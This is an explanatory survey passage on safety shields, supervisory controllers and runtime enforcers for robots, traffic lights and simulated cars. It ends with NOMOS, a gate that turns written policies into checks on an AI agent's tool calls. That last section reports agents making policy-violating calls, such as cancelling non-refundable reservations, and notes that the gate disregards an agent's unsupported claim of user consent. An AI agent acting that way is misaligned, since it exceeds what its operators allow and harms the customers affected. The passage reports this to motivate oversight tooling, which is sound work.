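*Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot* (Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar approach to a robot arm on a mobile base at another Sheffield research centre. The robot carries a metal blank to a milling machine, takes the finished part to a tumbler that smooths it, and returns to its starting position. The operator programs the milling machine, supervises the tumbler and steps in if the robot fails to load it.

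The researchers identified four steps with a significant risk: three journeys across the shop floor and the loading of the tumbler. On a journey, the robot has three possible responses to a hazard:

| Response | Delay | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 20 | 0 |
| Take a detour | 15 | 1 |
| Slow down | 13 | 2 |

While loading the tumbler, the arm can stop, press less hard, or continue normally if the risk is below a threshold.

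In this model, the designer chooses the probability of each response the controller can make to a hazard. For example, a controller that stops in 60% of cases and takes a detour in 40% has an expected delay of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 15 = 18 and an expected risk of 0.4 each time the hazard occurs. PRISM computed the total expected delay and risk for 456,976 combinations of such probabilities in just under an hour on a laptop, and the researchers kept the Pareto-optimal ones. Unlike EvoChecker, this search could not miss a combination on its list, but the number of combinations grows quickly with each additional hazard.

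Stefanakos and colleagues tested one controller in a single run of a digital twin. The robot reached the tumbler first, and the operator joined it there. The log records a stop command 14 seconds after the operator arrived, while the robot was idle. The operator inspected the part and left, and the controller let the robot resume 23 seconds after the stop command. The run shows that a stop and a restart work in the simulation, but a single run cannot test the expected delay or risk. They left the trial on the real robot for later.

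### How much depends on the guesses

Both studies use estimates. Gleirscher and colleagues had no accident data from the company and could not collect any in the laboratory, so they used "best guesses" for the probabilities. Stefanakos and colleagues assumed their hazard probabilities and risk levels, but note that cameras or wearable sensors could supply measurements.

Gleirscher's description of YAP uses different rates for the same cell. The operator enters against the rules in 20% of cases, and an unhandled hazard at the welding spot leads to an accident in 5% of cases. The range finder still fails in 5% of cases. The following table applies both sets of rates to the simplified chain of events from earlier.

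| Assumed rates | Accident without a controller | Accident with a controller |
|---|---|---|
| 10% entry, 20% accident, 5% sensor failure | 2% | 0.1% |
| 20% entry, 5% accident, 5% sensor failure | 1% | 0.05% |
| 10% entry, 20% accident, 10% sensor failure | 2% | 0.2% |

The probability of an accident differs by a factor of two between the first two rows, but in both the controller makes an accident 20 times less likely. In the third row, where the range finder fails twice as often, the controller makes an accident only ten times less likely. In this simplified case, how much the controller helps depends on the range finder's failure rate, and guesses about the operator affect only how dangerous the cell appears. A company with a limited budget for measurements should therefore measure the range finder's failure rate first if it wants to know whether the controller is worthwhile. It would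 need all three rates to check the cell against an absolute limit on accidents.

The scores for delay and risk can change which controller is best. For a single hazard on the mobile robot, doubling its probability doubles the expected delay and risk of every response, so the responses keep the same ranking. But if a detour added 17 units of delay instead of 15, a controller that stops half the time and slows down half the time would have a lower expected delay than a detour, 16.5, at the same risk, 1. A designer free to choose those probabilities would then have no reason to use detours.

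Gleirscher and colleagues argue that their results depend more on the order of the values than on exact numbers, and that it is easier for engineers to judge which of two modes is more dangerous than to judge by how much. The order supports the broad finding that emergency stops everywhere give the lowest risk and the lowest productivity, but whether 3% more output is worth 40 more risk points depends on the size of the numbers. The fourth controller in the productivity table loses to the fifth by one risk point, 59 against 58, so a small change in the scores could make it Pareto-optimal again.

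*LeanSafeHRC* uses no probabilities, so it avoids these guesses. Its proof needs only a ranking of the monitor's responses, with continuing at one end and an emergency stop at the other, so it cannot show how much output a milder response saves. The proof also takes the measured distance to the person as given, so it does not cover sensor errors such as a missed detection.

How the operator is modelled also adds uncertainty. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a survey, describes methods that model people as opponents, as collaborators or as agents with uncertain behaviour. Modelling the operator as an opponent gives a guarantee that covers the worst case, but it may lead to more blocking than a trained operator requires. The 2022 welding model instead treats the operator's behaviour as a matter of chance, and its results do not cover an operator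 who deliberately defeats the safety measures. Gleirscher and colleagues planned to move to *stochastic games*, which combine chance with players who have their own aims.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe *uncertain Markov models*, which represent incomplete knowledge of the probabilities. An engineer might state only that the range finder misses between 2% and 10% of entries. In the simplified chain, with the other two rates unchanged, the probability of an accident when a controller is used would then be between 0.04% and 0.2%. If 0.2% is acceptable, the company does not need a more precise estimate of the miss rate.

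Another option is to update the estimates while the robot works. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) does this for a robot that helps people dress, combining probabilistic model checking with Bayesian inference, which revises a probability as new observations arrive. In the welding cell, this could work well for estimating how often operators enter, since entries are frequent enough to count. Updating the 20% accident rate would be much slower, because a safe cell should produce very few accidents.

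## Correcting a controller only when necessary

The welding-cell controllers switch a whole machine into another mode and keep it there until the hazard has cleared. By contrast, a *shield* sits between a controller and the equipment, checks each output before it takes effect, and replaces only the individual outputs that would break a safety property.

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, developed the method for computer hardware, where a design may be too large for a model checker or come from a supplier who keeps it secret. Their program builds the shield from a few safety properties, without looking at the design.

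### A shield for a traffic light

Their main example is a controller for the lights where a highway crosses a farm road. It has to satisfy three properties:

- The two roads never have green at the same time.
- Both roads have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green cannot pass from one road to the other without a step in which both have red.

Lights that always showed red on both roads would satisfy all three properties, but no traffic could move. Bloem and colleagues therefore set two requirements. *Correctness* means that the design and the shield together always satisfy the properties. *Minimum interference* means that the shield changes an output only if necessary, and as little as possible.

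The second requirement can be stated exactly with two numbers. One measures the severity of the design's violations, and the other measures how far the shield's outputs deviate from the design's. The deviation must never exceed the severity, so when the design commits no violation, the severity is zero and the shield may change nothing.

Earlier enforcement methods could halt a program or hold back its actions until they were known to be safe. But a traffic light has to show a signal at every step, so the shield must replace a bad output immediately, before any later inputs arrive.

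A replacement can also cause further corrections. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the design switches the green straight to the highway. The shield could keep the farm road green, but if the design still shows green for the highway in the next step, the shield has to correct that output too. If the shield shows red on both roads instead, it avoids the second correction.

Bloem and colleagues limit such sequences with a *k-stabilizing* shield, which may deviate from the design for at most k consecutive steps after a violation, including the step of the violation. Their program first tries k = 1 and raises k if no shield exists.

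The limit assumes that violations are rare. If the design commits a second violation during the recovery period, the shield permanently enters a fail-safe mode. It still enforces the properties but no longer limits its deviations, so it could keep the lights red forever. A shield with k = 1 never enters this mode because its recovery period ends in the same step as the violation.

To test the method, Bloem and colleagues added two bugs to a published traffic light controller. One sometimes moved green directly from the farm road to the highway. The other turned only the highway red for an emergency vehicle. The program built a shield with k = 1 in a fraction of a second. These are the important steps of a 15-step run:

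| Step | Emergency vehicle | Design's output | Shield's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | Farm road green | Farm road green |
| 7 | No | Highway green | Both red |
| 8 | No | Highway green | Highway green |
| 12 | Yes | Farm road green | Both red |

The shield changed only the outputs at steps 7 and 12, and the highway light turned green one step late. Because the researchers added the bugs deliberately, the run shows how the shield works but not how often it would have to correct a real controller.

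### Working out what the controller meant

After a correction, the outputs that the shield should accept next depend on the controller's intended behavior. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with two outputs that can each be on or off. The outputs must always match, and once they turn on, they must stay on for three steps.

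The specification has three states, F, S and T. In F, the outputs may stay off, which leads back to F, or turn on, which leads to S. They must be on in S, which leads to T, and in T, which leads back to F.

A monitor keeps a set of states in which the controller might be. An output counts as a violation only if it is forbidden in every state of the set. The monitor then assumes that the controller meant one of the allowed outputs, and it keeps every state to which those outputs would have led. Part of the resulting table looks like this:

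| Current set | Both off | Outputs disagree | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|
| {F} | {F} | {F, S}, violation | {S} |
| {S} | {T}, violation | {T}, violation | {T} |
| {T} | {F}, violation | {F}, violation | {F} |
| {F, S} | {F} | {F, S, T}, violation | {S, T} |
| {S, T} | {F, T}, violation | {F, T}, violation | {F, T} |

Suppose the outputs disagree while the set is {F}. The intended outputs may have been both off or both on, so the set becomes {F, S}. If both outputs are off in the next step, only F allows that, so the set shrinks to {F}. If both are on, the set becomes {S, T} and the uncertainty remains. If the outputs disagree again, no state in the set allows it, so the monitor records a second violation.

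The shield has to choose its replacement before any of this evidence arrives. The number of corrections that follow from a single mistake depends on the choice:

| What the controller meant | Shield turns both off | Shield turns both on |
|---|---|---|
| Both off, and off afterwards | 1 correction | 3 corrections |
| Both on for three steps, then off | 2 corrections | 1 correction |

In the bottom left case, the shield starts the three steps one step late, so it has to keep the outputs on when the controller turns them off. Neither replacement is always better.

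For some specifications, no value of k is large enough. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a surveillance drone that must leave a restricted zone within two time steps. The planner orders it to stay too long, so the shield sends it to a neighbouring location. The planner continues as if the drone were still in the zone and orders it to places it cannot reach directly. The shield must also replace these orders, and the drone may never get back to where the planner assumes it is.

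This mission uses an *admissible shield*. If the shield can guarantee that its deviation will end, it ends the deviation as soon as it can. Otherwise, it picks the replacement that could end the deviation soonest with the controller's help. For example, the drone can catch up if the operator tells it to wait where the planner assumes it is. An admissible shield can also recover from any number of violations, so it needs no fail-safe mode. The design makes sense for a drone operator, who has no reason to work against the shield.

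### The least restrictive supervisor

A shield that waits until a correction is necessary must still act before an accident becomes unavoidable, and an older theory shows how to find the last moment when it can. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied *supervisors*, which watch a system's events and disable some of them. A supervisor can disable *controllable* events, such as the opening of a door, but not *uncontrollable* ones, such as a machine breakdown. Like SMOF's interventions, a supervisor can remove possibilities but cannot force the system to act.

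The goal in supervisory control theory is to find the least restrictive supervisor that meets the specification. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall that this requirement was needed because disabling every controllable event often gives a correct but trivial solution. The theory was poorly received at first. One anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and only the third journal accepted the original paper.

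Ramadge and Wonham's survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) includes an example small enough to solve by hand. A cat and a mouse live in a maze with five rooms, and each animal has its own doors:

| Animal | Starts in | One-way doors | Two-way door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Room 2 | 2→0, 0→1, 0→3, 1→2, 3→4, 4→0 | Between 1 and 3 |
| Mouse | Room 4 | 4→3, 3→0, 0→4, 0→2, 2→1, 1→0 | None |

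The supervisor can close every door except the cat's door between rooms 1 and 3. The animals must never be in the same room, and they must always be able to return to their starting rooms.

This is a *safety game* on a graph. The supervisor decides which doors are open, and its opponent, the environment, moves the animals through them. A state gives the cat's room and then the mouse's, so the game starts in (2, 4) and has 25 states. For the moment, consider only the rule that keeps the animals apart:

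1. Remove the five states in which both animals are in the same room. This leaves 20.
2. Remove every state from which the environment can force its way into a removed state. In (1, 3), the cat can walk through the door that cannot be closed and reach the mouse. The same is true in (3, 1). This leaves 18.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes. Here, a second round removes nothing.
4. Allow every move that stays inside the remaining set, which is called the *winning region*.

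The resulting rules keep the animals apart and keep a door closed only when opening it could let the environment force them to meet. Bloem and colleagues use the same computation to decide when a shield may interfere. The shield acts when an output would take the system out of the winning region, which may be several steps before a violation.

SMOF considers only the step before a catastrophe, so it could not make the gripped box safe by stopping the arm's rotation. The repeated removal in step 3 would have produced a safe rule that also stops an empty gripper from tilting too far, but the robot could then no longer use those tilted positions.

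The 18 states include some dead ends. Suppose the mouse has moved to room 3 and the cat then goes from room 2 to room 0. The controller must keep the cat out of room 3, where the mouse is, and room 1, from which it could reach the mouse through the open door. The mouse's only exit leads to the cat. All three doors must stay closed, so neither animal can ever move again. The safety formula AG ¬cata holds, but universal permissiveness fails for the starting state.

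The requirement to return removes nine states from which no path leads back to (2, 4). Step 2 must then run again, because the environment could force the system into one of the newly removed states. In this maze it cannot, so nine states remain, and the animals can reach six of them from the start. The supervisor keeps the mouse in room 4 whenever the cat has left room 2, and keeps the cat in room 2 whenever the mouse has left room 4.

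### When there is one best rule set

The maze has a single most permissive solution. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016) explain in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* that this also holds generally in the basic theory. If any supervisor keeps the system safe and leaves a path to a completed task from every reachable state, exactly one such supervisor is the most permissive.

In the maze, a set of safe states is acceptable if no unclosable door leads out of it and every state in it has a path back to the start that stays within the set. Merging two acceptable sets gives another acceptable set, so merging all of them gives the largest one.

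This argument holds if the system only has to be able to complete its task, but it can fail if the system *must* complete it. Suppose a robot has to return to its charger eventually. A rule that allows at most ten trips before charging is acceptable, but a rule that allows eleven is also acceptable and more permissive. A rule with no limit is unacceptable because it would let the robot stay away forever. Since every acceptable limit can be raised, there is no most permissive acceptable limit.

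*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield with a setting for how strongly it pushes a learned controller to meet such requirements. In the demonstration, a simulated robot collects rewards but must also keep visiting certain cells. Raising the setting makes the robot visit those cells more often but moves it further from its learned behaviour. Users can change the setting during operation, for example when the battery runs low.

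A single best rule set may also fail to exist if the supervisor cannot see everything. Imagine a robot that can take a left or a right corridor to the same gate. The gate is safe to open only if the robot came from the left, and the supervisor cannot see which corridor it took. The supervisor has two safe options:

- Allow both corridors and keep the gate closed.
- Allow only the left corridor and open the gate.

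Each option allows something that the other forbids. Combining them would allow both corridors and an open gate, which is unsafe. A designer has to decide whether the right corridor or the gate matters more.

Wonham and colleagues explain that researchers have restored a single best answer by accepting only supervisors that meet stricter conditions on what they can observe. That answer is best only within this smaller group, and a more permissive supervisor may exist outside it. The control problem is also intractable in general when the supervisor observes the system imperfectly, as Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*.

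If rule sets are instead merged so that an event needs every supervisor's permission, the combination can block tasks that are achievable under each supervisor alone. Masson therefore tested the runway robot's permissiveness again after combining its rules. Ramadge and Wonham proved that combining two supervisors this way works only if every sequence of events that both allow can continue to a completed task that both allow.

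### Three meanings of "no more blocking than necessary"

Shields, least restrictive supervisors and SMOF are all designed to avoid unnecessary blocking, but they measure it differently. Bloem and colleagues limit how often the shield changes an output. Ramadge and Wonham seek the largest set of allowed actions. SMOF checks whether the states required for the system's tasks remain reachable.

Another experiment by Bloem and colleagues shows how these measures can give different results. An arbiter controls access to a bus, a connection that several parts of a chip share. Once a locked burst of four transfers has started, no other access may start until it ends. The researchers added a bug that made the arbiter count a transfer too early, so it tried to start a second burst at step 7, one step before the first had ended.

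The shield blocked the start, but the arbiter continued as if the second burst were running. It did not repeat the request, so one corrected output suppressed the entire burst even though the bus was free from step 8.

Suppose a different shield had blocked the start at step 7 and then issued it at step 8. If the arbiter's other signals suited the later start, the two shields would compare as follows:

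| Measure | Shield by Bloem and colleagues | Shield that delays the start |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected outputs | 1 | 2 |
| Outputs the property allows at step 7 | No start | No start |
| Outputs the property allows at step 8 | Start or no start | Start or no start |
| Second burst | Lost | Runs one step late |

The original shield corrects fewer outputs, but the one that delays the start lets the task finish. Both allow the same set of outputs, so comparing those sets doesn't help choose between them. A supervisor that can only disable events could not save the burst, because it would have to issue the start itself.

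In the maze, the largest set of allowed actions conflicts with the tasks. Rules that only keep the animals apart allow more moves than Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor, but one of the extra moves can trap both animals permanently.

The number of corrections also depends on the controller, while the set of allowed actions does not. For example, the runway robot's monitor corrects nothing if the controller never tries to turn right into a lamp. Designers who claim minimum interference therefore need to say which measure they mean, and people who depend on the system's work should ask how the monitor affects its tasks.

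### Shields on learned controllers

Recent studies often put shields on controllers trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. Anand and colleagues distinguish *pre-shielding*, in which the shield restricts the available actions during training so that the controller learns to work within those limits, from *post-shielding*, in which the shield corrects the controller after training.

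*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) reports both safety violations and task performance for controllers that learn to choose *options*, which are courses of action that last several steps. On a large map, the shielded method had 87% and 83% fewer violations than the only two competing methods that also solved the task consistently. These figures are averages over ten training runs.

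The remaining methods also had few violations on this map, but they never learned to solve the task. Counting violations alone would have made them look successful. On a second map, which included random events, every method performed nearly as well as possible, and the shielded method still had the fewest violations.

This shield relies on probabilities, so it made violations rarer but did not rule them out. One version uses a critic, a learned component that makes estimates for the controller. When the critic was trained in advance, violations on the large map were close to zero. The reductions of 87% and 83% come from the harder case, in which the critic was still learning.

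A shield can also help a controller learn its task. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent has to cross a grid where it may slip into lava. The shield calculates the risk of each action and blocks any action whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and had few safety violations. Without a shield, it eventually earned reasonable rewards but violated the safety requirement throughout training.

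Changing a shield during training can temporarily lower the controller's rewards. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields that are updated as more data about the environment arrive. In one experiment, rewards fell after the first update, at around 1,000 episodes, and recovered as the controller adapted to the new shield. Testing the controller immediately after such an update would overstate how much work the shield prevents in the long term. Some of the loss can be permanent, because a shield also takes away rewards that the controller could earn only by taking risks.

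## A driving agent on a highway

A shield on a learned driving agent has to deal with other cars, which it cannot control and may not detect. Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues at the University of Bergamo built such a shield, which they call an *enforcer*, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time* (2025). The simulator and driving agents come from a case study that the ABZ 2025 conference on formal methods set for its participants.

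### Rules that run alongside the agent

The enforcer's rules form an *abstract state machine*. Its states can hold any data, including exact speeds and distances instead of a few classes. Each rule updates this data when its condition holds. All rules whose conditions hold act in the same step, so the researchers made the conditions mutually exclusive to keep two rules from choosing different actions.

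Each decision takes four steps:

1. The agent observes the road and chooses to speed up, slow down, carry on or change lane.
2. The enforcer converts the observations into metres and metres per second.
3. A simulation program runs one step of the state machine on these values and the agent's choice.
4. The car carries out the resulting action until the next decision, half a second or one second later.

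The program executes the model itself, so nobody has to rewrite the rules as separate monitor code.

The main condition is a safe following distance d from a published model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety:

**d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2c**

Here v is the car's speed, ρ its response time, a its maximum acceleration and b its braking rate. The car in front has speed w and maximum braking rate c. The first two terms give the distance the car covers if it accelerates throughout its response time, and the third gives its braking distance afterwards. The last term subtracts the braking distance of the car in front. If the result is negative, d is zero.

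Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second and all three rates are 5 metres per second squared. With a response time of one second, d = 20 + 2.5 + 62.5 − 40 = 45 metres. With half a second, d is about 21 metres, so a faster enforcer can let the car follow much more closely.

| Rule | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Go safe | The gap is at most d | Slow down |
| Go super safe | The gap is at most the largest possible d, for a car at top speed behind a stationary one | Slow down |
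| Go fast safely | The gap exceeds d by a set share, such as 70% | Speed up |
| Keep right | The lane to the right is free | Move right |

With the same rates and a top speed of 40 metres per second, "go super safe" requires a gap of 245 metres. The car can see only 200 metres ahead, so it would brake for every car in view.

### What the model checker proved

The researchers used nuXmv, a successor to NuSMV that can handle real numbers. They first wrote the properties in linear temporal logic, which describes single paths instead of CTL's tree of futures, but nuXmv could not prove them. They then rewrote them as invariants, which it could. For the rule set that combines "go safe" and "go fast safely", the invariants are:

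- If the gap is at most d, the next action is to slow down.
- If the gap is above the upper threshold, the next action is to speed up.
- If the gap lies between the two, the agent's own action stands.

These invariants show that the rules choose the intended action, but none of them is about collisions, so they are much weaker than AG ¬cata. The car's safety depends on the distance formula and on "slow down" making the car slow down.

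In this simulator, the "slow down" action may not slow the car. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied the same case in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* and found that the supplied agents' actions only raise or lower a target speed. If a car is moving at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "slow down" changes the target to 15 and the car still accelerates. An enforcer could therefore satisfy all three invariants while the car sped up towards the car in front.

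Prebet and colleagues built their own model of the cars' motion and used a theorem prover to show that a car on a single lane never hits the one ahead or behind, however long the trip lasts. The proof requires a minimum braking rate, a maximum time between decisions and a starting gap from which the car can still avoid a crash. It does not cover the supplied agents, because their "slow down" action violates the model's assumptions. The researchers therefore trained a new agent whose brake action always brakes.

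### Crashes, distance and delay

Bergamo's experiment used two kinds of agent. The base agent's training penalised collisions and rewarded speed and staying in the right lane. The adversarial agent's training rewarded collisions. Each combination of agent, rules and decision rate had 50 runs of up to 100 simulated seconds.

The cars crashed in 210 of 400 runs without the enforcer and in one of 800 runs with it. The adversarial agent caused 200 of the 210 crashes, so the total is weak evidence of how much the enforcer helps an agent that is trying to drive well. The table shows results at one decision per second.

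| Lanes | Agent | Rules | Crashes in 50 runs | Mean distance | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base | None | 0 | 0.97 km | – |
| 1 | Base | Go super safe | 0 | 0.08 km | 15% |
| 1 | Base | Go safe | 0 | 0.89 km | 21% |
| 1 | Base | Go safe, go fast safely | 0 | 1.44 km | 40% |
| 1 | Adversarial | None | 50 | 0.08 km | – |
| 1 | Adversarial | Go safe | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% |
| 3 | Base | None | 4 | 1.97 km | – |
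| 3 | Base | Go safe, go fast safely, keep right | 0 | 2.01 km | 49% |
| 3 | Adversarial | None | 50 | 0.35 km | – |
| 3 | Adversarial | Go safe, go fast safely, keep right | 1 | 1.97 km | 50% |

"Go super safe" cut the base agent's distance by 92% on a single lane, where that agent had not crashed. It also changed the smallest share of actions. Bombarda and colleagues explain that when no car is visible ahead, the enforcer is inactive and the base agent slows to a stop. "Go super safe" brakes early, so the car in front drives out of sight and the agent then stops. "Go fast safely" changed far more actions and made the car travel further, because it overrides the agent's unnecessary slowing.

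The study reports how many actions the enforcer changed, but it did not measure how many of those changes were unnecessary for safety. Some clearly were, since "go fast safely" replaces actions that were already safe. A shield built for minimum interference would leave those actions alone.

The base agent's lack of crashes on a single lane does not show that "go safe" braked needlessly there either. Prebet and colleagues report that the simulator's other cars rarely brake hard. When they made the car in front perform an emergency stop and limited their own agent's braking, the agent crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. With a monitor that replaced unsafe actions, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. To count unnecessary interventions, a researcher could return to each one, let the agent's original action go ahead, and test it against the hardest braking that the specification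 allows.

The rule for keeping right unexpectedly reduced the base agent's distance in the right lane from 1.79 to 1.34 kilometres. That agent had already learned to prefer the right lane, while the enforcer moves right only when it detects no car ahead there.

Enforcement added at most 6.07 seconds of computing time to an average run of 200 decisions, or about 30 milliseconds per decision, including the time to start and stop the model. This is short compared with the half second between decisions, but the study gives no figure for the slowest single decision.

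The one crash under enforcement happened because the car could observe only the four nearest vehicles ahead. Another vehicle in its lane came into view only while the car was overtaking, too late for an enforcer that acted once a second to prevent the crash. At two decisions per second, the same setting produced no crashes in 100 runs.

### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

The simulator gives the enforcer exact positions for the vehicles it can observe. On a real road, a monitor has to work out positions from cameras and laser scanners. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argue that this forces the designer of a conventional monitor to give up one of three properties:

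- A *verifiable* monitor is small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- A *tolerant* monitor intervenes only when the proposed action would be a safety risk.
- A *sensitive* monitor keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions.

A monitor can be any two of simple, sensitive and tolerant. One that never lets the car move is simple and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is simple and tolerant. To be both sensitive and tolerant, a monitor has to distinguish real obstacles from harmless ones, which usually requires large neural networks that nobody can verify.

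Snowflakes reflect a scanner's laser, so some of the measured points seem to show an obstacle just ahead. To avoid braking for snow, a simple monitor might brake only when at least 10% of the points are close, but it could then miss a motorcycle that covers fewer. With a lower threshold, snow would stop the car on an empty road. Filtering out the snow would solve both problems, but the filter would then need to be verified too.

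Jackson and colleagues classify existing systems in the same way. Automatic emergency braking may act too late to prevent a collision, so it is not sensitive. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can be both tolerant and sensitive, but it relies on the car's full perception system. The Bergamo enforcer would have the same weakness outside the simulator, because its verified rules would depend on unverified distance estimates.

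### Evidence that a small monitor can check

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, and the proposed solution, *certified control*, relies on this difference. The main controller interprets the scene and sends the monitor a *certificate* containing the proposed action and the sensor readings that show the action is safe. Each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller cannot forge the readings it selects.

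For driving ahead, the evidence is a set of laser points. Each point proves that the straight line from the scanner to it was clear. The controller removes the points it believes to be snow, and the monitor makes three checks on the rest:

1. Every point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
2. The points reach across the whole width and height of the lane.
3. The gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

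If all three checks pass, no obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within stopping distance. If a controller mistook a real obstacle for snow and removed the obstacle's points, it would leave a hole, and the certificate would fail the third check.

Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates when the way was clear. When the researchers made the controller ignore plastic cables representing fallen branches, the monitor rejected the controller's certificate. The monitor had 32 lines of code. The controller had 2,162, all but 98 of them from general-purpose libraries. The researchers proved the monitor's code correct by hand and checked the geometric argument with Z3 for up to 100 points.

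The monitor no longer relies on the controller to keep the car safe, but still relies on it to avoid unnecessary stops. If a bug produces a poor certificate, the monitor stops the car even when the road is clear, so a proof about the monitor cannot show that such stops will be rare. Jackson and colleagues consider this reasonable when software has failed, but concede that it becomes a problem when stopping is itself risky.

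The design has other drawbacks. The sensors must sign their data and remain trusted, and the controller must be able to justify its decisions, which rules out a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering. The laser certificate treats a paper bag like a rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall, thin pole. The test car always required the clear distance needed at top speed, even when it was moving slowly.

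### When the rules leave no way forward

Traffic rules can leave a car stuck even when its perception is perfect. Suppose a vehicle has broken down ahead and the line beside the lane is solid. The car must not hit the vehicle or cross the line, so it stops and waits. AG ¬cata holds, but EF (past the vehicle) fails for as long as the vehicle stays there. The rules permit only stopping, without the clash between interventions that was possible on the runway robot.

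Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, point out that "stay in lane for all times" counts as a safety specification in formal logic because it says that something must never happen. A checker therefore treats leaving the lane exactly like a crash, although drivers often have good reason to do it.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, consider it often intractable to list all the combinations that would need an exception. A designer can instead rank the rules. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a *rulebook*, which gives each rule a priority and a score for how badly a planned path violates it. Some rules may have equal priority, and others may have no order between them.

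Halder and colleagues use a complete ranking of the rules and compare paths *lexicographically*. The path that violates the top rule less ranks higher, and the next rule is used only to break a tie. In their example of a broken-down vehicle, the worst path causes a collision. Another makes the most progress but never returns to its lane. The best path passes the vehicle and then returns.

They turn this comparison into a single number by rounding each violation to one of a few levels. With three rules and four levels from 0 to 3, for example, the number could be 16 × (first rule) + 4 × (second) + (third). A path that violates only the third rule, at level 3, scores 3 and is preferred to one that violates only the second, at level 1, which scores 4. A one-level difference in a higher rule always outweighs any violation of the lower ones, whereas in an ordinary weighted sum, enough progress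 might compensate for a collision.

Ranking the rules does not guarantee that the car gets past. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the rules against crossing solid and dashed lines rank above the minimum speed rule. When a slow car meets an obstruction while faster traffic approaches in the next lane, the planner breaks the speed rule and stops the car. The same ranking would make waiting the least serious violation for the car behind the broken-down vehicle. To let it pass, the designer has to rank making progress above the rule against crossing a solid line.

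The right order of rules can depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may rank above lane rules. The order can also create new dangers. In an experiment from *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), a car following one rulebook stayed in its lane while overtaking a stationary vehicle and passed closer than the clearance rule allowed.

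A ranking of the rules also provides a test for unnecessary violations. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a method that fails a path if another path exists that violates only lower-priority rules. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies such a test to a car that passed slightly too close to a pedestrian, with a violation score of 0.01. The planner found a path that kept the required distance by leaving the lane a little and driving below the minimum speed, so the original path failed. The test for unnecessary blocking works the same way.

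Perception errors make rule rankings harder to apply. Mehdipour and colleagues call priorities under uncertainty "a widely open problem". In their example, a car ranks keeping clear of pedestrians above keeping clear of parked vehicles, but recognises pedestrians less reliably. If it detects both, it may have to choose between probably violating the lower-ranked rule and possibly violating the higher-ranked one, and the ranking alone does not determine which is worse.

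## Written policies turned into checks on an AI agent's tool calls

In the cases so far, engineers wrote the safety rules in a form that a program could check. Companies that use AI agents usually start from a policy written for people. An *AI agent* here is a language model that acts by calling *tools*, which are functions such as "cancel a reservation" or "send money". The company includes the policy in the model's instructions and relies on the model to apply it before every call.

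An agent's tools may not check whether a call follows the policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service tools that carry out any correctly formatted call, even if the policy forbids it. An agent can therefore cancel a non-refundable reservation without anyone seeing an error. In simulated customer service, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found in *NOMOS* that policy violations made up 66.3% of record-changing calls at an airline and 30.8% at a retailer.

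The NOMOS system turns a written policy into a *gate*, a monitor that allows or blocks each tool call and cannot intervene in any other way.

### From a sentence to a rule

NOMOS prepares the rules in four stages:

1. **Parse.** A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. **Extract.** A language model turns each clause into candidate rules of the form "block these tools when this condition holds". It has to choose the condition from a fixed list. NOMOS runs this stage five times and later keeps only the rules that most runs produced.
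3. **Resolve.** A program checks every candidate and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. **Materialize.** A program writes out the surviving rules, each with the clause it came from, and a report of all repairs and rejections.

Only the second stage uses a language model. Before the first stage, a person has to write the list of conditions and two tables. One table shows which tools can satisfy each condition, and the other shows which inputs each condition depends on.

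For example, the airline's policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". NOMOS turns it into a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights when the reservation is in basic economy. The gate needs a reservation number to test this condition, and that number is one of the tool's inputs.

When the agent proposes a call, the gate checks it against the rules using only facts from real tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent's claim that the user has agreed has no effect. If the gate refuses the call, it returns an error that names the rule and its clause, so the agent can try something else. Each decision takes about three microseconds.

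Some rules block a call *while* a condition holds, and others block it *until* a condition holds. If the gate lacks the relevant fact, it allows the call under a "while" rule and blocks it under an "until" rule. Missing information can therefore let an unsafe call through under the first kind of rule and block a safe call under the second.

### Checking rules without running the agent

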